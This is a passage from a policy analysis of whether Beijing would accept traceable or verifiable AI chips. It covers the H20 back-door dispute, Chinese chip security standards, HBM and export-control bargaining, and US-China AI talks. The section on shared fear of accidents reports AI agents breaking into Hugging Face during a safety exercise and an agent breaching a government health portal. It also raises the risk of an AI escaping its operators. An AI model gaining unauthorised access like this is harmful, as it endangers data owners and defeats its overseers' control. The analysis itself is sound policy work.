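Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, still asked it for "convincing security proofs". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, then called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", according to Notebookcheck's *China linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips*. The account suggested that a hardware back door could allow a remote shutdown. That would especially worry a Chinese owner, who could replace suspicious software but not a circuit inside the chip.

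By 12 August the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work, including such work at private companies. Thubron reports that the industry ministry also wanted Alibaba and ByteDance to explain why they had chosen the H20 over domestic chips. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said that similar investigations of other American chips could follow.

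The CAC doesn't seem to have published any finding that the H20 contained a back door. China also had other reasons to put pressure on Nvidia. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that the summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm. Warning companies off the H20 also helped Huawei and its Chinese rivals. The security argument may well have been partly a pretext.

The security concern was probably more than a pretext, though. The strongest warnings covered government and national security work, where a foreign government could do the most damage by switching off chips. The CAC also followed American proposals closely enough to respond to a bill that had not yet passed a committee. Chinese officials therefore understand what tracking and shut-off functions can do, and treat foreign control of them as a threat.

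The episode is much weaker evidence of Beijing's views on functions under Chinese control. The CAC objected that Washington might be able to track or disable chips in China, but Beijing could still want the same ability for itself.

### What Chinese standards ask of the chip

Four months after the summons, the Cybersecurity Association of China (CSAC), an industry body, published its *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025). Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head and other chip designers helped draft the standard, as did large customers such as China Mobile. It took effect on 28 May 2026. An association standard doesn't have the force of law, but this one shows which functions China's main chip designers were willing to endorse publicly.

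| Function | Status | How testers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Required | Read the maker's documents or query the chip |
| Refusing older firmware | Required | Try to install an older version |
| Identity certificate based on a root of trust | Recommended | Request the certificate chain and verify it |
| Secure boot | Recommended | Alter the firmware and try to start the chip |
| Protection against attacks that measure power use or radiation | Recommended | Take at least 100,000 measurements while the chip uses its key |
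| Confidential computing | Recommended | Try to read protected memory, including with physical probes |

The standard also forbids any outside interface that bypasses the chip's protections to reach its internal memory. This would rule out a crude back door, regardless of who asked for it.

The identity certificate is the most useful function for tracing chips. Its purpose in the standard is to check a chip's identity when the chip connects to a system. If Xiamen's platform requested such a certificate from every card, an operator could no longer claim to have cards that don't exist, and would find it much harder to pass off one card as another. Nobody seems to have combined the platform with the certificate yet. The certificate is also only recommended, so a chip can meet the standard without one.

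The standard does not require chips to report their location, count their operations or accept a remote shut-off. If Beijing urgently wanted these functions, the standard would have been an obvious place to require them. Beijing could still order them privately, but there is no public sign that it has.

### Control over what leaves China

Chinese export rules focus on the knowledge behind the chips. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. They include design technology for "2.5-dimensional" and three-dimensional AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. A 2.5-dimensional chip has several dies side by side on an interposer, the usual arrangement for accelerators with high-bandwidth memory. Exporting this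 design technology would require a licence.

The proposal doesn't cover finished accelerators. The commerce ministry has said in published answers that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls, so Huawei could sell Ascends abroad without this licence. No other Chinese rule seems to specifically track where exported or resold accelerators end up. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that the same draft may extend controls to important solar manufacturing equipment as well as the know-how, so the ministries evidently know how to control hardware and chose not to do so for AI chips.

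The law firm's article, dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, but one part is already in force. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, companies must register the export and give details such as the recipient and end use. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that it is not yet settled exactly which activities companies must register.

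If the draft becomes law, it could affect verification, because Huawei might need a licence to show foreign inspectors the design files for an Ascend chip. The ministry plans to approve some exports almost automatically, such as those for work on international standards or for having a chip made abroad. It has not mentioned inspections, but an agreement could presumably add them.

### Why Beijing might want to trace more

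The most pressing reason for the Chinese state to trace its AI chips is scarcity, which US rules on renting chips abroad have made worse since November 2026. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of disruption to their plans, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. As more companies compete for Ascend chips, officials may have to decide who gets them, and would then want to know whether the chosen buyers had used, hoarded or resold them.

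Subsidies give officials another reason to trace chips. A local government that subsidises domestic chips will want to know whether the data centre installed them and whether customers use them. The Xiamen platform seems well suited to this, since it separates domestic computing power from Nvidia's and shows how heavily the chips are used. These are the clearest signs that officials want detailed information, and they concern industrial policy more than safety.

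Powerful models may also become a reason to trace chips. The October draft would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the global top ten. Officials can count a model's parameters directly, but without records of the chips they have to take the developer's word for its training compute. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, so the need for chip records is not yet urgent, but it could become urgent if labs move their largest runs to domestic chips. DeepSeek is already training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascends, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

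The case for tracing exported chips is weaker for now. Outsiders have already taken a 910C apart, and Huawei exports so few chips that Beijing can learn a lot by asking one company.

### Why it might hold back

Military secrecy is probably the strongest reason to leave some chips out of a national register. A register that showed the location and workload of every large cluster would be a prime target for American spies. The "secure and reliable" certification clears chips for security-sensitive sectors, so the same Ascend models may well be used in both commercial and military data centres. Beijing could keep separate records for the military, but then its civilian regulators would not have the complete list.

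Provinces may also be reluctant to report hourly figures, because many have promoted data centres as a source of growth and the figures could show that expensive chips stand idle. This is an inference, as there is little direct evidence of provinces refusing to report. But coordination is incomplete. In September 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, listed unfinished top-level design among the problems of China's computing economy.

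Companies have more obvious reasons to resist. The leading labs kept training their flagship models on Nvidia chips despite years of official encouragement to switch, so Beijing doesn't always control even which chips they use. Hindustan Times also reports that China has several large clusters built with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Their operators would have good reason to keep those chips out of an official database. Some officials may also prefer not to ask about them, because Beijing has told companies to stop smuggling but badly needs the computing power.

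Cloud companies would also object on commercial grounds. Customer names and hourly usage reveal which customers are expanding or in trouble, and a local government with access to this data may own a competing data centre.

Beijing probably wants to trace the chips that it subsidises or that operators rent out. It is harder to tell whether Beijing wants equally detailed records of private clusters, where a frontier lab would be most likely to train.

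### What Chinese experts say

CAICT's report treats computing power mainly as an economic resource that should raise productivity and serve more customers, and the action plan has a similar emphasis. The plan calls for third parties to assess how trustworthy computing services are, but this concerns trust between buyers and sellers. Neither document proposes monitoring chips to limit dangerous models.

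A few prominent scientists have gone further. In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed a joint statement calling on governments to monitor large data centres. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. In September 2024, another statement from the series called for research into how states could verify safety claims, potentially including those of other states.

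These statements show that respected Chinese scientists can publicly support compute monitoring and verification. But the statements are joint documents with Western colleagues, don't discuss Huawei's chips, and don't bind the Chinese government. There seems to be very little public Chinese research on how foreign inspectors could check Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Would Beijing let others look?

The systems Beijing is building send information from data centres up to cities, provinces and the national node. Their plans do not mention access for foreign governments. Chinese law could also restrict such access. For example, the National Data Administration's statistical survey on data resources cites a rule against giving outsiders any information that identifies a respondent, or using it for anything except statistics. It is unclear whether that survey covers computing centres, and Beijing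 could write an exception to the rule.

The commerce ministry says China supports dialogue with other countries, based on mutual respect and equal benefit, about the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. That leaves room for talks about verification, but it falls well short of an offer to open a data centre to inspection.

The H20 episode makes a refusal harder to defend in principle, because Beijing told a foreign chipmaker to prove that its product had no hidden functions, and Washington could ask Huawei for the same proof. But the CAC made that demand about chips inside China, and Chinese officials would surely distinguish protecting their own networks from letting Americans examine them.

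Beijing could offer a summary instead, such as the number of Ascends in each province. This would be easier to accept than inspections and could help check Huawei's production figures. But if the summary came from the public computing network, it would probably leave out the chips in private and military clusters, which American officials would most want to find.

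## What could persuade China to build agreed features into its chips?

China would probably value relief from US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more than any other offer, because it would let Huawei finish far more Ascend chips. This offer is also risky, because an agreement would then have to govern many more chips. Equal limits on American labs would fit an agreement better, but President Trump has refused to slow those labs down. Public accounts of the US–China talks up to late November 2026 do not mention verification or features inside chips.

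### Memory and chipmaking tools

Huawei could use foreign memory immediately. If it had enough logic dies, another 7 million HBM stacks, the number Samsung rushed to China in December 2024, would be enough for about 700,000 Ascend 910Cs after packaging losses. Those chips would provide roughly 550,000 H100e of compute, over 60% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Permanent relief would have a much larger effect. In Epoch's extreme scenario for 2028, Huawei gets ten times as much HBM from abroad as from Chinese suppliers. That is implausible if Huawei has to rely on smuggling, but less so if it can buy legally.

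| Huawei in 2028 | Chinese HBM only | With ten times as much foreign HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Output | about 1 million H100e | about 11 million H100e |
| 100-day runs of 10^27 operations possible at once, on paper | 3 | 38 |
| Compute hidden by a 5% counting error | 50,000 H100e | 550,000 H100e |

SMIC might not be able to make enough logic dies to reach the larger figure, but even half that figure would make the inspectors' job several times harder.

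Washington could stop the sales later, but it could not recover memory already installed in Ascend chips or stored in warehouses. Chinese firms would surely stockpile again, because the last ban came with a month's warning. Scher and Thiergart expect chips with adequate security to take at least two years to develop, so HBM sold in 2027 would go into chips without the agreed features. China would therefore receive much of its reward before inspectors had any of those features to check.

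The United States could instead allow HBM exports only as Huawei's chips pass inspection. Huawei needs about five HBM stacks for each working 950DT, counting packaging losses, so suppliers could deliver five more each time a chip passed. This would be far safer than lifting the ban, but Huawei could put the imported memory in its inspected chips and save CXMT's memory for undeclared ones. By 2028, Chinese HBM alone could be enough to build undeclared chips for three runs of 10^27 operations, so inspectors would have to count China's own HBM too.

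Chipmaking tools would raise China's output for longer, since a lithography machine can run for decades. But the tools need foreign parts and servicing, so the United States and its allies would keep some leverage after delivery. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines would help SMIC most, but Congress seems very unlikely to approve their sale while it considers the Match Act, which would tighten existing export limits.

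A smaller concession would be to keep allowing foreign firms to service existing machines. Foreign engineers would then stay in Chinese factories, where their knowledge helps outsiders estimate production. China might well object that the United States was asking for something in return for what China already has.

China would give up secrecy about its factories and some control over Huawei's firmware in exchange for either kind of relief. Relief could also weaken China's drive for self-sufficiency if Huawei preferred Korean memory to CXMT's. That may not worry Beijing much, because CXMT can sell all the ordinary memory it makes at a large profit. The main drawback for the United States would be a stronger rival in AI. American chip designers would also have to compete with Huawei for HBM.

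### Access to better Western chips

Washington has already tested this offer with Nvidia's H200, without asking for any changes to Chinese chips. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out the conditions, which include:

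- The total processing power exported to China and Macau must be less than half of what US customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' performance before export.
- The exporter must submit the buyer's procedures for keeping out banned users, including those who connect remotely.
- The sale must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American buyers.

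Beijing was reluctant from the start to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200s. Chinese customs temporarily stopped clearing the chips, and officials reportedly told companies not to buy them unless necessary. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), citing The Information, officials planned to approve purchases only in special cases such as university research. They were also considering requiring buyers to purchase a proportion of Chinese chips.

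Few H200s had reached China by mid-2026. Licensed shipments there brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). American refusals don't explain this, since Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data reported in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. If those chips all performed like the H200, which does as much arithmetic as an H100, their combined computing power would roughly equal that of Huawei's whole output for 2026.

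Sales then picked up, with Nvidia selling Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If all ten buyers had obtained that many, the $2.4 billion would work out to $24,000 for each of 100,000 chips, which is a plausible price.

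The same article says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia's sales for the quarter can't include them all, because $2.4 billion would then be only $4,000 a chip. Either most of them belong to someone who hasn't yet sold them to a Chinese customer, or the count is wrong. If the count is right, Beijing was holding back compute worth two-thirds of Huawei's annual output.

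On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, did not say why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Jensen Huang, the main advocate of these sales, had resigned five days earlier over extramarital affairs, one with a woman whom US authorities were investigating for possible links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November (Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026)). It is unclear whether shipments will resume. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been "a paucity of orders" (Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026)).

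Chinese companies want Western compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the US rule of 16 November against such renting "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. But any agreement would be with Beijing, which has mostly chosen to protect Huawei's home market. More H200s would therefore be a weak incentive for it to accept inspections of Ascend chips.

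Newer Nvidia chips would be more tempting. About 226,000 of Nvidia's average 2026 chips would provide as much compute as Huawei's output for the year, and Nvidia makes 26 times that many. The chips could also carry the agreed features from the start, so the extra compute would be governed. This is the main advantage of offering chips rather than memory. However, the offer would shrink the United States' lead, and Congress is already considering a ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips.

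China might also expect to get those chips without building in the agreed features. In November 2025 Bessent suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China once they were a few generations old, perhaps in 12 or 24 months (Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*). A year later Trump repeated that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China, though he said he would also accept selling none. If Beijing believes the US will sell it older chips, it can wait for them.

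### Equal limits and inspections

Under equal rules, American and Chinese labs would accept the same ceiling on training runs, and Nvidia chips in American data centres would carry the same features as Huawei's Ascend chips. The rules would limit China's strongest competitors and let China check what they are doing. China would give up its chance to overtake them with very large runs, but its shortage of chips already makes such runs difficult.

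The United States would lose more from any ceiling, because its labs have far more compute. Trump said after his September summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He came close to refusing inspections as well as limits.

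Beijing does not want to slow down either. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed using technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI. A State Council plan from August 2025 targets more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. A proposal to halt progress would probably fail in both capitals.

The two governments might accept a ceiling set above anything their labs currently plan. It would prevent little at first, but inspectors could test their equipment while neither side had much reason to cheat. Congress would still need to pass a law to put the features in American data centres.

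### Selling Ascends that customers can check

Huawei could add some of the features for commercial reasons. A bank in Malaysia or a ministry in Brazil might want proof that an Ascend chip is running approved firmware and hasn't exposed the customer's data. To make that proof checkable, Huawei would have to publish its root certificate and a list of approved firmware. Preferably, it would also let an outside laboratory examine the design. Huawei would give up some secrecy, and Beijing would lose the option of secretly using Huawei's keys against those customers.

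This could also help China's wider diplomacy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Foreign governments that use Chinese models might be more willing to run them on Chinese chips if they could check those chips themselves.

Washington could also reward China by exempting foreign customers from its May 2025 warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips, if those chips had the agreed features. American chipmakers would face more competition abroad, but not much while Huawei can't fill its orders in China.

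For that reason, the offer is worth little to Huawei today, but it could be worth a great deal around 2030 if output grows as fast as in Epoch's optimistic calculation. An agreement that covered only exports would also leave out the chips in Chinese data centres. But if Huawei used the same die at home and abroad, those chips would already have the hardware needed for a wider agreement.

### Shared fear of accidents

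An AI system that escapes its operators could harm both countries, and recent incidents have made the danger more concrete. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would likely prompt one government to notify the other.

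Notifying each other of serious AI incidents would require no changes to chips. Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to involve serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. China would gain early warning but give up some secrecy about its failures. The United States would give up about as much secrecy.

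In the next step, chip features could help verify a shutdown. Suppose a Chinese lab lost control of an agent and Beijing said that the lab had shut down the cluster. Without such features, Washington would have to take Beijing's word for it. Attested firmware or a trusted power sensor could show that the chips had stopped. Asking for such proof would be a narrower request than permanent monitoring, and each side could imagine needing it from the other.

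Fear can also push the two countries apart. Bessent said in November that American labs should keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An accident might bring the governments together, but an attack that one government blamed on the other could end the talks.

### What the governments have discussed so far

The first AI dialogue took place around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026. When the visit ended, the two sides said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the stated purpose is to exchange views on "risks and benefits", and neither passage mentions chips. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House uses "super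 intelligence", while Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept "AI" in its own text (Mint).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Under this plan, the two sides would exchange information, but neither would have to prove anything to the other.

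Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety but did not mention US chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The scope of the incident channel was still unclear.

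The American side made two further claims. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

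Officials may have discussed verification privately. In public, they have treated chips only as something for the United States to sell or withhold.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China has little reason to accept limits because it is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up. The November meeting did not go far enough to disprove his view.

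The hopeful experts VOA interviewed don't expect much more in the short term. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Placing inspectors at SMIC would take many more steps. Still, an incident channel would need technical staff on both sides, who could later work on verification.

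### What China could trade instead

All these inducements assume that Beijing would give access to its chips in return for concessions, but it has other ways to get them. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that Chinese controls on critical minerals helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

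On 24 November 2026, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce is also due to expire. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington tightens its chip rules further. If Beijing can win relief from US controls on memory or chipmaking tools by promising to keep exporting minerals, it has no need to let outsiders into its chip factories. To prevent this, American negotiators would have to keep their best inducements out of ordinary trade talks, but so far the two governments have handled trade and AI at the same summits.

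### China's record with inspectors

China has accepted foreign inspectors in its industry before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when the treaty took effect in 1997, and has since received hundreds of inspections, many of them at ordinary chemical plants. The plant inspections are the closest precedent for inspecting SMIC, because the plants are commercial and have trade secrets to protect. But the US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance with the convention, citing research on drugs that could be used as weapons.

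China has been more guarded about its nuclear programme. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it doesn't have to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It volunteered for some in the 1980s, but inspectors can choose only from a list of civilian sites that China provides. It also stopped sending the agency annual figures for its civilian plutonium after those for 2016. A similar arrangement for AI would cover some commercial data centres and leave out the military ones.

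Bilateral limits have been even harder to negotiate. In 2020 China refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, saying its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. In 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it could make the same argument about size and tell the United States to cut first. It would probably prefer a treaty open to many countries, with the same duties for all.

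False accusations could also do lasting damage. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually allowed a search in a Saudi port. The search found none, and the United States refused to apologise. Chinese officials would remember this if an American intelligence tip led inspectors to a data centre that had broken no rules.

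### How the bargaining changes by 2030

American offers are worth most to China while it is short of memory. If Epoch's optimistic calculation for 2030 is right, China will make enough HBM for 12 to 18 million H100e a year, and Beijing will have much less reason to accept the agreed features in exchange for Korean memory. By then, Washington would also want controls on Ascend chips more urgently, because there would be many more of them. That is a good argument for negotiating early, even though easing export controls early adds to the stock of ungoverned chips.

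China's chip output might grow without bringing it much closer to the United States. If Nvidia keeps growing at its recent pace, Huawei would still make only 2% or 3% as much compute as Nvidia in 2030. If the Chinese government had expected to catch up and saw the gap persist, it might become more interested in equal limits. If Nvidia's growth slowed and the gap narrowed, China would have less to gain from such limits, but American officials might start to want them.

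The schedule is tight in either case. Development takes at least two years, so to get the features into the Ascend 980, due in 2029, the two sides would have to agree on them in 2027. Xi faces a Communist Party leadership congress that year, and Trump leaves office in January 2029. The next president would decide whether to keep supplying the memory or chips that Trump had promised. Beijing has already seen Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again within months.
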